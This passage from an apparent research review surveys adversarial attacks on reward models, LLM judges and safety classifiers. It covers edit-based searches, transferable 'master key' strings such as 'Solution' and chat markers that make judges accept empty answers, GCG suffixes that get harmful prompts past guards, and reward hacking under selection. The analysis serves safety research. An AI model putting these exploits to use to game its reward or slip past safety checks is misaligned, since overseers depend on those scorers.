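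A reward model is supposed to measure quality, so each piece of nonsense probably lowers the reward, and the attack must make up that loss elsewhere. Words that fit the context avoid much of the loss. For the example guide to a racial slur generator, masked-model swaps needed 195 edits, gradient-guided swaps 371 and simple string edits 4,295. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The three models also differ in size and training data, which could account for some of the difference.

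The masked-model attack may also succeed more often because its edits sometimes improve the response, as they did when they added warnings to that guide. Tamber and colleagues didn't check whether the edited responses were still as bad as before, so some of these successes may not be real errors by the reward model. Typos and token fragments rarely make an answer better, so nearly all the successes of the other two attacks are real errors. A human review of the edited texts would probably narrow the gap, but it's impossible to say by how much.

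Tamber and colleagues also started only from responses that every model ranked correctly, so their result doesn't cover the prompts on which reward models are weakest.

The result doesn't depend on a single reward model, however. The researchers repeated the attacks on three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2:

| Skywork model | Simple string edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
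| 1 billion parameters | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) |
| 3 billion parameters | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) |
| 8 billion parameters | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) |

Masked-model swaps had the highest success rate and needed the fewest steps on all three models. The gradient-based attack needed fewer steps than random edits on the two larger models but not on the smallest. All four reward models are based on Llama, so other families might behave differently.

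### Attacking a reward model trained against gradient swaps

Adversarial training shows a scorer manipulated texts while it is learning and penalizes it for overrating them. Ebrahimi and colleagues had found that training on gradient-guided flips cut their attack's success on the news classifier from 98.2% to 69.3%, but they tested the trained model only with the same kind of attack. Tamber and colleagues tested theirs with all three sources of edits:

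| Training of the 3B reward model | Simple string edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Against gradient swaps, medium strength | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% |
| Against gradient swaps, high strength | 30.3% | 42.0% | 89.7% |
| Against string edits, medium strength | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Against string edits, high strength | 29.7% | 70.0% | 95.0% |

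At medium strength, training against gradient swaps cut the success rate of gradient swaps by 27 points, but cut that of masked-model swaps by only about 2. A developer who tested the model only with the gradient attack would badly underestimate how easy it still is to fool. Combining several kinds of adversarial training left the success rate of masked-model swaps at the same 97.0%, though it led to slightly better chatbots in later RLHF.

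Training against gradient swaps also reduced the success of string edits from 93.3% to 73.7%, and to 30.3% at high strength. This suggests that gradient masking doesn't explain the reward model's resistance to gradient swaps, because masking wouldn't affect string edits, which don't use the gradient. Training against string edits also made gradient-guided swaps less effective. The reward model seems to have become better at giving low scores to garbled text, whatever produced it. This helps less against masked-model swaps because they produce more readable text.

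The average number of steps for masked-model swaps rose from 48.6 to 76.2 after medium training against gradient swaps, and to 140 after strong training. The training therefore gave some protection against masked-model swaps, though most attacks still succeeded within 512 steps.

A small query budget can make a defense look much stronger than it is. Tamber and colleagues tested string edits on the retriever with a search limited to 8,192 scores per text, one-sixteenth of the full budget. The search fooled the ordinary retriever 72.2% of the time, but fooled a retriever strongly trained against string edits only 9.3% of the time. With the full budget, the rates were 99.7% and 78.0%, so most of the apparent robustness came from stopping the search too early.

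### Weak optimizers and missing gradients

Gradient-guided swaps may also have done poorly on reward models because the search that used them was weak. Zou and colleagues compared four gradient attacks on the same task, making a chatbot output an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded 88% of the time. AutoPrompt, which differs from GCG mainly in choosing one position in advance at each step, succeeded 25% of the time. PEZ and GBDA never succeeded, so testing only those two could have wrongly suggested that the model's gradients were useless.

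Tamber and colleagues' gradient attack used a fairly strong search by these standards, keeping a beam of 16 texts and running the scorer on every candidate. But it tried only 16 gradient-guided variants of each text per step. The gradient's estimates rank swaps unreliably, so a gradient attack benefits from testing many shortlisted swaps before choosing one. Testing more variants of each text per step might have worked better with the same total number of scores.

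*Claudini* (2026) reports that better-tuned gradient attacks succeeded against an open safety classifier 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best existing gradient attack. Even a state-of-the-art result can therefore understate how effective gradient attacks could be.

Random changes have a mixed record as a substitute for gradients. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that their gradient attack fooled the news classifier far more often than random character changes did, although the random attack also lacked a beam search. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that even their defended model could fail after enough random changes.

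### Which exploits gradient attacks miss

These experiments don't identify any exploits that gradient attacks can never find. Gradient-guided swaps failed on 14 of the 300 attempts against the main reward model, but a longer search or a better optimizer might have succeeded on those. Swaps alone can't shorten an answer, but an attacker with the weights can also delete tokens.

There is better evidence that gradient attacks can take longer to find exploits. On all four untrained reward models, gradient-guided swaps needed more steps than masked-model swaps, from about 1.4 times as many on the largest Skywork model to about twice as many on the smallest. Gradient-guided swaps needed fewer steps on the retriever and the reranker, so gradients aren't slower in general. They may be slower only on scorers that penalize garbled text, and reviewing the edited answers could reduce the difference.

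The best-supported and most practically important finding is that training can hide exploits from a gradient attack. After strong training against gradient swaps, those swaps succeeded in 42.0% of attempts, while masked-model swaps succeeded in 89.7%. Gradient-free tests can also miss exploits. After strong training against string edits, which need no gradient, a test with string edits found exploits in 29.7% of attempts, while masked-model swaps found them in 95.0%. A test is therefore most likely to miss exploits when it uses the same kind of edits as the training.

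## Whether an exploit for one scorer fools another

Most of the attacks described so far targeted the same scorer that guided the search. An exploit transfers if it also fools a scorer that the search never queried. Attackers care about transfer because they may not be able to query a closed commercial scorer thousands of times, but they can search on an open one as much as they like. Developers care because they often combine scorers, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Some strings fool judges from several companies, but others fool one judge almost every time and another almost never.

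### How to measure transfer

A transfer test has a source, which is the scorer used in the search, a target, which is the scorer the researchers then try to fool, and a criterion of success. It also needs the target's error rate without the exploit. Suppose a target accepts 40 of 100 bad responses as they stand, and 45 after someone appends a string found on another scorer. Reporting a success rate of 45% would credit the string with 40 errors that the target makes anyway. If b is the unattacked error rate and a is the attacked one, then

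(a − b) / (1 − b)

gives the increase as a share of the responses that the target originally rejected. Here it is 5/60, or about 8%.

How the researchers choose the string also matters. If they try 30 strings on the target and report the best one, they are using the target's own scores in the search, and some of that string's success will be luck. An attacker who gets only one attempt would do worse.

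If a string fails to transfer, that doesn't show the target scorer is safe, because both scorers can have the same kind of weakness but respond to different strings. Suppose judge A accepts the single word "Solution" as an answer, while judge B rejects it but accepts "Here is my answer:". Both judges accept an introduction with no answer after it, but testing B only with A's string would not reveal B's weakness.

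### Phrases that work on many judges

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) ran an early test of transfer between LLM judges in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* They looked for a short phrase that would raise the grade of any text it followed, and developed it on FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters. Their gradient-free search starts with an empty phrase, tries every word in an English word list, adds the one that raises the average grade most, and repeats. They also tried GCG, a gradient-based attack, and found it less effective.

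The search needs the judge's output probabilities because it uses the expected grade, which is the sum of each grade multiplied by its probability. For example, if a judge gives grades 3 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each, the expected grade is 3.5. A small change in wording can raise this number even if the most likely grade stays the same.

On FlanT5-xl, adding four words raised the average grade for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5 for summaries, and from 2.93 to 4.63 for dialogue replies. Phrases optimized for pairwise comparisons raised the average probability of winning only from 50% to between 51% and 57%, probably because the judge has to compare the altered text with a competing one.

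Raina and colleagues then tried the grading phrases on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. Phrases that raised the grade for a dialogue's continuity worked on nearly all of them. Phrases aimed at overall quality transferred less well to the stronger models, and the results for summaries were mixed. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases than to longer ones, perhaps because the later words exploited quirks of FlanT5-xl. The abstract's claim that judges give maximum scores regardless of the text is therefore too general. These models are now old, but the experiment showed that an attacker could find phrases using a small open judge and fool a larger closed one with them.

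The "master keys" that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2025 transfer more widely. On a range of judges, they tried ten strings: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table shows how often judges accepted them as correct answers, averaged over the ten strings and five datasets, along with the highest rate for any one string on any one dataset:

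| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The strings work better on the Llama judges than on Qwen2.5-72B, where the researchers first saw the problem. They work much worse on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the same family. A shared model family is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer.

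The judges also differ in which questions they are fooled on most often. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the strings 28.2% of the time on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, but only 0.7% of the time on a dataset covering many subjects. GPT-4o accepted them more often on the mixed dataset (10.4%) than on AIME (3.6%). Testing a string on only one dataset could therefore give the wrong impression of whether it transfers.

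### From a yes/no judge to a grader

Li and colleagues tested whether exploits found for one type of scorer also fool another. Their beam search had found strings that flip the verdicts of Llama-3.2-3B, a yes/no judge. They inserted these strings into 100 rejected responses from RewardBench and scored them with LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a reward model that grades from 1 to 5. The share of responses graded 4 or 5 rose from 37.7% to 80.9%. At face value, the increase equals 69% of the responses originally graded below 4.

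However, 80.9% is the average rate for six strings, the one that worked best on the 70B model at each length from two to seven tokens. Their rates range from 64.5% to 100%. The researchers list between 20 and 31 candidates for each length, so selecting the best ones makes the average higher than the rate for a typical string.

The reported rates also don't match their definition. A share of 100 responses should be a whole percentage, but two of the rates are 74.1% and 64.5%. All six equal 20 divided by the number of strings listed for that length, such as 20/27 and 20/31, so they may measure something other than the share of responses that fooled the model. The average grade rose from 2.68 to 4.16, which suggests that the strings had an effect, but the size of the increase in high grades is unclear.

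Both models belong to the Llama family, and most of the effective strings contain special markers from Llama's chat format, sometimes followed by "YES". The test is therefore evidence of transfer between model sizes and output formats, but not between model families.

### Strings that fool one judge and not another

The same method gave very different results on judges that developers had trained specifically to check answers. Li and colleagues pooled the strings from their six general-purpose judges and counted a question as flipped if any string worked on it:

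| Target | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Many subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 96.5% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 2.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% | 2.5% |
| general-verifier | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.01% | 3.8% |

Strings found on other models fooled Omni-Judge far more effectively than the few found by searching it directly. Omni-Judge mostly continues a student's answer with attempts at an answer, so a beam search over its predictions rarely reaches the chat markers that fool it, while general-purpose models produce those markers readily.

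Despite the low rates for general-verifier, strings that imitate the form it fills in can fool it. Li and colleagues wrote ten of these. One gives 999 as the student's answer, then adds fake headings for the true answer and for a student's answer that matches it. Together, the ten strings flipped the verdict on 32% of MATH questions, but only 1% of GSM8K questions.

The two studies of master keys also disagree about general-verifier. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH questions, while Li and colleagues report that all ten master keys together flipped 0.0%. For Omni-Judge, the figures are 49.4% for a blank space and 0.01% for all ten keys. The blank space is one of the ten keys, so together they can't flip fewer questions than it does alone. The two setups must therefore differ, perhaps in the prompt or in how the researchers read the verdict. Zhao and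 colleagues' figures fit better with Li and colleagues' own training runs, in which general-verifier approved unfinished solutions.

Exploits for safety classifiers can also be specific to their target. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) used GCG to add suffixes to harmful prompts until a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa scored them as safe. Of the 49 successful attacks, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, which the attack hadn't targeted, flagged 37, and another classifier, Text-Moderation, flagged 46. So at most 24.5% and 6.1% of the attacks transferred, respectively. The true rates may be lower, because either classifier might have missed some of these prompts even without the suffix.

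The reward models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked with Adv-RM had different weaknesses, and the attacks rarely transferred from one to another. There was some weak transfer involving the Skywork model, but none between the two Nemotron models.

Adv-RM's design makes transfer unlikely because it rewards disagreement between the target and a second reward model. The attack on the 340B Nemotron model used the 70B one as its second model, so a response that fooled both would have earned a poor reward during the search. The lack of transfer from the 70B model to the 340B one is more informative because that attack used a different second model. In general, a search that rewards disagreement finds exploits that don't transfer, so their failure to transfer is weak evidence about how many errors the scorers share.

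### What scorers have in common

Scorers may share errors because they share a base model, preference data or formatting. The evidence on formatting is the most direct. Li and colleagues tested Omni-Judge, which is a Llama model, and two Qwen judges with strings from the judge's own family and from other families:

| Target | Strings from its own family | Strings from other families |
|---|---|---|
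| Omni-Judge | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 4.8% | 1.5% |

Strings from other families were less than a third as effective against Omni-Judge as strings from its own family, even though there were more of them (572 compared with 265). The researchers then removed every outside string that contained a chat marker, the name of a chat role, or a word such as "answer" or "yes". The rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% for Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% for Qwen3-30B. Omni-Judge's vulnerability to outside strings therefore comes almost entirely from formatting and stock words. Ordinary text also fools Qwen3-30B easily, so exploits from any family tend to work on it.

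Whether an exploit transfers also depends on the judge's prompt. Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, so the judge saw only the response and the known answer. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate for the master keys fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a dataset of open-ended questions. The same model can therefore respond very differently to an exploit under different prompts, so an attacker who copies the model but guesses the prompt may overestimate transfer.

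For reward models, the evidence is less direct and comes from comparing how they rank short answers. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.55, so, ignoring ties, two models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way on average.

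The average τ between a model and the website visitors who had ranked the same items was only 0.29, meaning they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. The models' rankings therefore agree more with one another than with the visitors' rankings, as one would expect if the models shared errors. But the visitors also saw pictures, so some of the gap may not come from errors.

The models also differ clearly. Five of the ten ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about logic and minds, first. An attacker who submitted "Sports bra" to the other nine would not get the top score.

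To explain the similarities, the researchers tested whether the correlation between two models' rankings of one-word answers was higher when the models had the same base model, the same developer, similar numbers of parameters or similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard. Each factor predicted similarity on its own, but leaderboard position accounted for most of the effect when the factors were combined. The best statistical model used only leaderboard position and base model, with coefficients of 0.69 and 0.05, and explained 80% of the variation. In their later study, Christian and colleagues say that base model alone explains 27%.

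The base model may still matter a lot, because its effect is hard to separate from that of leaderboard position. The models in 2nd, 3rd and 5th place all use the 27B version of Gemma, and the six between 10th and 20th all use Llama. The 80% may also be too high. The researchers describe using the whole table of correlations, and if this includes each model's comparison with itself, part of the fit is automatic because each model matches itself in both ranking and leaderboard position.

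The later study's experiment with identical training data is stronger evidence that reward models inherit biases from their base models. The researchers also found that Llama's preference for words about achievement and Gemma's for words about relationships appear in the base models' word probabilities before any reward model training.

To compare the language models across their whole vocabularies, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between them as if it were a reward model. Training with a KL penalty raises the probability of high-reward responses, so one can work backwards from a change in probabilities to a reward that would explain it. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, this reward is proportional to ln(q/p), plus a constant for each prompt. But the ratio can be enormous for junk that neither model would write, so they weighted it:

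½(p + q) · ln(q/p)

A word with p = 0.2 and q = 0.4 gets 0.21. A code fragment with p = 10⁻¹² and q = 10⁻⁹ gets only about 3 × 10⁻⁹, although its ratio of q to p is 500 times as large. When asked for the greatest thing ever, the chat versions of Llama 3 favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to the chat versions of Gemma 2, in all 21 combinations of model sizes.

Preference data can also make reward models more alike, as the narrowing gap in the experiment with identical data showed. If labellers consistently preferred longer answers, for example, both reward models could learn to overrate length. These experiments measured how models rank words and did not test whether exploits transfer, so they don't show how often an attacker could use the tendencies that scorers share.

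### What averaging reward models can fix

Developers sometimes average the scores of several reward models, known as an ensemble, to make reward hacking harder. Suppose each of K reward models gives a response its true reward plus a shared error b and an independent error with variance σ². The average of their scores then has an error of

b + (average of the independent errors)

where the second part has variance σ²/K. With b = 3 and σ = 2, going from one model to 16 reduces the standard deviation of the independent part from 2 to 0.5. The shared error stays at 3 however many models there are.

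*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for language models trained on an ensemble's average reward. A larger ensemble brings the trained model closer to the one that the true reward would produce, but only if the average is unbiased. If the reward models share a bias, training converges on a model that satisfies the biased reward.

Averaging the scores of several reward models doesn't completely remove errors the models don't share. If an exploit adds 6 points to the score from one of three models and nothing to the others, it still raises the average by 2, which could be enough for the exploiting response to outscore a better one.

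Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models in reinforcement learning and for choosing among sampled responses. They found that optimizing for one reward model may not raise the score from another trained on the same data, which means that many of the errors that optimization exploits are not shared. Ensembles therefore did better than single reward models. They did better still when their members came from different pretraining runs rather than differing only in the random seed for later training, which fits the evidence that reward models inherit errors from pretraining. But even these ensembles didn't prevent several types of reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors.

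### Layered safeguards

The same issue arises when a developer puts several safeguards around a chatbot and an attack has to get past all of them. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that an input gets past each of two safeguards, the probability that it gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks and the failures are independent, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.6, both miss 6.4%.

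Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured such correlations for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot with weak safety training. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through. For comparison, they ran the same attack twice with no safeguard, and the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, by at most 0.026, well within the measurement error.

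The safeguards thus tend to fail on the same requests, but this may be because some requests are easier to get a chatbot to answer. Controlling for how easy each request was removed 71% of the association between safeguards, excluding pairs with the guard model. The attack also wrote new prompts for each safeguard, so these correlations don't measure whether the same prompt fools both safeguards in a pair. When the researchers used identical prompts, four of the seven safeguards let almost all the adversarial ones through.

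The guard model, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, provided most of the protection, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A safeguard that queries the chatbot with several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote reduced it to 65%, and the other five safeguards had no clear effect. But the guard was less effective against a different attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts. That attack got past the guard 19% of the time with one-thirtieth of the search budget.

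Testing safeguards individually also overestimated how well they would work together. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the full set than Alotaibi and Ahmed had estimated from the individual results. The full set also refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with an estimated 60%.

An attacker who knows about a second scorer can also search for texts that fool both. When Leong gave an attacker the weights of two classifiers from the same family, the attacker got both to score harmful prompts as safe in 11 of 20 cases. A second scorer that the attacker doesn't know about may catch exploits aimed at the first, but it offers less protection once the attacker can include it in the search.

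## Telling a systematic weakness from a lucky error

An exploit that works on several unrelated scorers probably reflects something they share. One that works on only a single scorer is harder to interpret. It may come from a systematic weakness, which is an error associated with a describable feature that recurs across prompts and wordings. Or it may be an idiosyncratic error, which affects only particular inputs and disappears after a small change to the wording, the prompt or the training run. A developer can look for a systematic weakness and try to fix it, but a long enough search will find idiosyncratic errors in any imperfect scorer.

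### Three things called noise

An LLM judge that samples its answers can say YES to a text and later say NO to the same text. Averaging several answers reduces this noise, which is also easy to measure. When Hu and colleagues sent Jev identical inputs repeatedly, errors appeared 0.17% of the time, far too rarely to explain their attack's success.

People also use "noise" for idiosyncratic errors, which stay the same from one query to the next. A reward model is normally deterministic, so apart from rounding it gives the same text the same score every time. Suppose a recipe that says "cook for ten minutes" scores 7.0 and an equally good one that says "boil for ten minutes" scores 7.9, but neither phrase has a consistent effect in other recipes. The gap is an accident of these two texts, even though it would appear every time they were scored.

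An apparent error by the reward model may instead reflect a doubtful reference judgment. Li and colleagues gave the reward model LMUnit some rejected responses from RewardBench without any exploit attached. It graded 30.2% of them 1 out of 5 and 28.3% of them 4. (Each published percentage corresponds to a whole number of responses out of 53, so this baseline probably rests on 53 responses, not the 100 that the paper mentions.) Li and colleagues attribute the high grades to the known tendency of LLM judges to inflate scores. But "rejected" only means that another response was better, so some of these responses may have deserved a 4. Settling this would require better reference judgments, not more queries to LMUnit.

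### How picking the best candidate inflates its score

Even a scorer with no systematic weakness overrates the winner of a search. Suppose that

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and normally distributed around 0, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and error has a standard deviation of σ. The variances add up, so scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²). When two independent normal quantities have a known sum, each one's expected share of the sum is its share of the total variance. A text with score s therefore has an average error of

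s · σ² / (1 + σ²)

With σ = 0.5, the error accounts for 0.25/1.25, or a fifth, of any score. The highest of 256 normal draws is on average about 2.83 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's score is then about 2.83 × 1.118 = 3.16, of which 0.63 is error and 2.53 is quality. This inflation is the selection effect. It grows quickly with σ:

| Spread of the error (σ) | Winner's score | Error | Quality |
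|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 0.63 | 2.53 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 6.32 | 5.06 | 1.26 |

The average error over all 256 candidates is still 0, and no feature of the texts predicts the error. The inflation comes entirely from choosing the winner by its score. Choosing by score is still useful, because even in the last row the winner is better than a random candidate.

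Scoring the winner again, and then scoring reworded versions of it, can tell the sources of error apart. If the error in the σ = 0.5 case varies randomly between queries, a second query on the same text will return 2.53 on average. If the error is fixed but specific to that exact text, the second query will return 3.16 again, and only changing the text, for example by rewording it, will bring the average down to 2.53. If a feature such as triple spacing caused the error, the score will stay high as long as the reworded text keeps that feature.

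### When errors have heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are a mild case because very large ones practically never occur. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the chance that an error exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so huge errors are rare but not negligible. A very high score then usually comes from a huge error rather than high quality.

As a crude illustration, suppose that the error is 10 for one text in 1,000 and 0 for the rest. Among 256 candidates, there is a 23% chance that at least one has the large error, and the winner's average quality is about 2.2. Among 5,000 candidates, about five have the large error, and one of them almost always wins. The winner is then the best of only about five texts, so the larger search lowers its average quality to about 1.1, even though the batch contains a text with a quality of about 3.7. With a true heavy tail, larger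 and larger errors would keep turning up as the search continued.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version by keeping only the texts that score above a threshold and then raising the threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the remaining texts falls back to that of unselected ones. If the error's tail is light enough, as a normal distribution's is, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

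A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem of overrated texts in reinforcement learning, because a model can write a hugely overrated text so rarely that its KL divergence from the original model is almost zero and still get a very high average reward.

To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 chatbot responses with one of them, Starling 7B. Most of the results looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran a faster variant of GCG against Starling. The best string it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's responses, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write that string. A policy that used it in 1% of responses would have a KL divergence from the chatbot of about 13 nats, as much as picking the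 best of 1.7 million samples.

This is only indirect evidence, because the researchers measured the spread of rewards, not of errors. Their positive result also requires error and quality to be independent, which they doubt is true in practice. And sampling can't reveal much about the far tail. On a Skywork reward model, Zhang and colleagues' random tokens scored well below ordinary answers, while their optimized gibberish scored far above them. A sample of 30,000 random strings would have been very unlikely to include one that scored as high as the gibberish.

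### Why a large pool of strings looks strong

The any-of-K rate, which counts a question as flipped if at least one of K strings works on it, has its own selection effect. If each string flips a question with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each string has an independent 1% chance of flipping any given question, a pool of 10 strings would flip about 10% of questions at least once, a pool of 100 would flip 63%, and a pool of 936 would flip 99.99%. Li and colleagues' pool for Llama-3.3-70B on the MATH dataset had 936 strings and flipped 99.85%. That figure alone would be consistent with a pool of nearly useless strings that each flipped a few questions by chance.

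The results for single strings rule this out. The best string flipped 32.7% of about 12,000 questions by itself. The sampling error on that many questions is under half a percentage point, so picking the best of 936 strings can't have inflated the figure much. Across all judges and datasets with enough data, the average string flipped 37.6%.

The 70 best strings leveled off at 71% because their flips overlapped, as one would expect if they exploit one weakness that affects only some questions. Many of the flips that the weaker strings added could be idiosyncratic errors. It would therefore be more accurate to say this judge has a systematic weakness on roughly 70% of questions than on nearly all of them.

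### Seven tests and what each rules out

No single test separates systematic weaknesses from lucky errors, but each of these excludes one explanation for an exploit that still works afterwards:

| Test | Explanation it rules out | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again with the same text | Randomness between queries | Useless for a deterministic reward model |
| Reword the text but keep the suspected feature | An accident of the exact wording | Rewording may change the text's quality |
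| Try new prompts | An accident of the prompts in the search | A real weakness may affect only one topic |
| Query a retrained copy | An accident of one training run | The copy can learn the same error from the same data |
| Query another scorer | A quirk of one scorer | The text may simply deserve its high score |
| Compare pairs that differ in one feature | Other differences between the texts | The edits may change more than the feature |
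| Spend the same search budget on harmless candidates | Search effort alone | The result depends on which harmless candidates one picks |

An exploit can fail several of these tests and still be useful to an attacker, who may need to get only one text past a guard. The tests matter more for reward hacking, because a model in training has to encounter an error repeatedly before it can learn to exploit it.

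The search budget is easy to overlook. Attack papers commonly compare the result of a long search with the score of a single unedited text, which confuses the effect of what is specific to the attack with the effect of having many tries. Searching over ordinary text with the same number of tries separates the two effects. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, reports that a search beat one hardened safety guard on 47 of 50 items, and that a search over benign text alone also beat it on 26 of those 47. On those 26 items, what is specific to the attack may have added nothing.

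### Testing the strings from the beam search

Li and colleagues' strings for yes/no judges have been through more of these checks than most exploits. Filtering out chat markers and stock words cut the any-of-K rate on Omni-Judge from 30.4% to 1.4%, but it also shrank the pool, which would lower the rate anyway. If the strings were equally effective and independent, though, a smaller pool alone would explain the drop only if the filter had removed about 96% of them. Omni-Judge more likely has a systematic weakness to those markers and words, but the filter removes so many kinds of string at once that the result doesn't show which ones matter.

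On Qwen3-30B, the rate after filtering was still 94.5%. The string "Okay,", submitted as the entire answer, got a YES on 65% of AIME questions, 85% of MATH questions, 87% of GSM8K questions and 50% of questions from a dataset covering many subjects, so the rate doesn't come from many lucky strings. The judge wasn't accepting everything, since it accepted at most 2% of ordinary wrong answers and at least 99.9% of correct ones. Stripping special tokens and tidying up the spaces in the strings before judging did not lower the rate, which was 96% without this cleanup and 97% with it.

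Results on new questions are more mixed. On average, 36.8% of the strings that worked on one dataset also worked on at least one other, and 10.0% worked on all four. Qwen3-4B had the highest shares, at 50.0% and 16.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that the vulnerabilities come from the models, not the datasets. That seems right for the strings that worked on all four datasets, but nearly two-thirds worked on only one, and some of those may be lucky errors.

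They also repeated the search on a new shuffle of the MATH questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, 436 of the 705 strings in the second run had also appeared in the first. On Llama-3.2-3B, only 2,175 of 5,861 had. These counts probably understate the overlap because they include only exact matches, and many of the new strings could be variations on old ones. For example, a chat marker followed by one line break counts as a different string from the same marker followed by two.

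The direct search of Omni-Judge found 35 wrong answers. They look much more like luck, since finding them took roughly 34,500 checks and each worked on only one question.

### Testing features of a reward model

Pairs that differ in one feature give the most direct evidence about reward models, especially with new prompts. Wang and colleagues used both, and ten of their 17 candidate biases held up. The history of one of them, triple spaces between words, shows what the selection effect does and doesn't explain. The search began with a description of minor typos, because one of the sampled answers contained one. The table shows how it changed from round to round:

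| Description | Change in reward | Share of pairs in which the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The change in reward from triple spaces rose to at least 1.00 on new prompts with each of the three rewriting models. If triple spaces had been selected by luck, the change should have shrunk towards zero. The earlier figure came from a small batch, so the increase may be partly chance, but the selection effect would have produced a decrease.

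Another way to avoid the selection effect is to state the hypothesis before looking at the test data. After the search found that invented quotations raise the reward, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader description by hand before seeing the test results. It covered any specific but made-up details about an event that never happened. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, and the judge preferred the altered answers in only 15.6% of pairs. Because the researchers didn't pick this description from a long list by its score, the estimate needs no correction for selection.

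A feature that fails on new prompts may still be a systematic weakness on a narrower set of prompts. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, the reward model favoured bold type but none of the six other kinds of formatting that Wang and colleagues tested. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. Lists often suit instructions, so this preference isn't necessarily an error, but it shows that averaging over topics can hide a consistent effect in one of them.

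### Bugs or features?

Researchers on image classifiers have had a similar argument since *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) challenged the view that adversarial examples are random flaws. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. If the correct label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is above 0. It is robustly useful if this average stays above 0 even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. They argue that image datasets contain many useful features that aren't robust, and that adversarial examples work by changing them. These features are patterns that predict the label but that people can't see.

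Their main experiment is ingenious:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.
2. Change each training image very slightly so that the classifier assigns it to a chosen wrong class.
3. Label the image with that wrong class. To a person, the dataset now looks entirely mislabelled.
4. Train a new classifier on these images only, and test it on normal images with their correct labels.

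When the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, it was right 43.7% of the time. In that version, a classifier that learned what dogs look like would get dogs wrong, because every dog in the training data would be labeled "horse", for example. The tiny changes must therefore have contained information that helps classify normal images, which random flaws would not contain.

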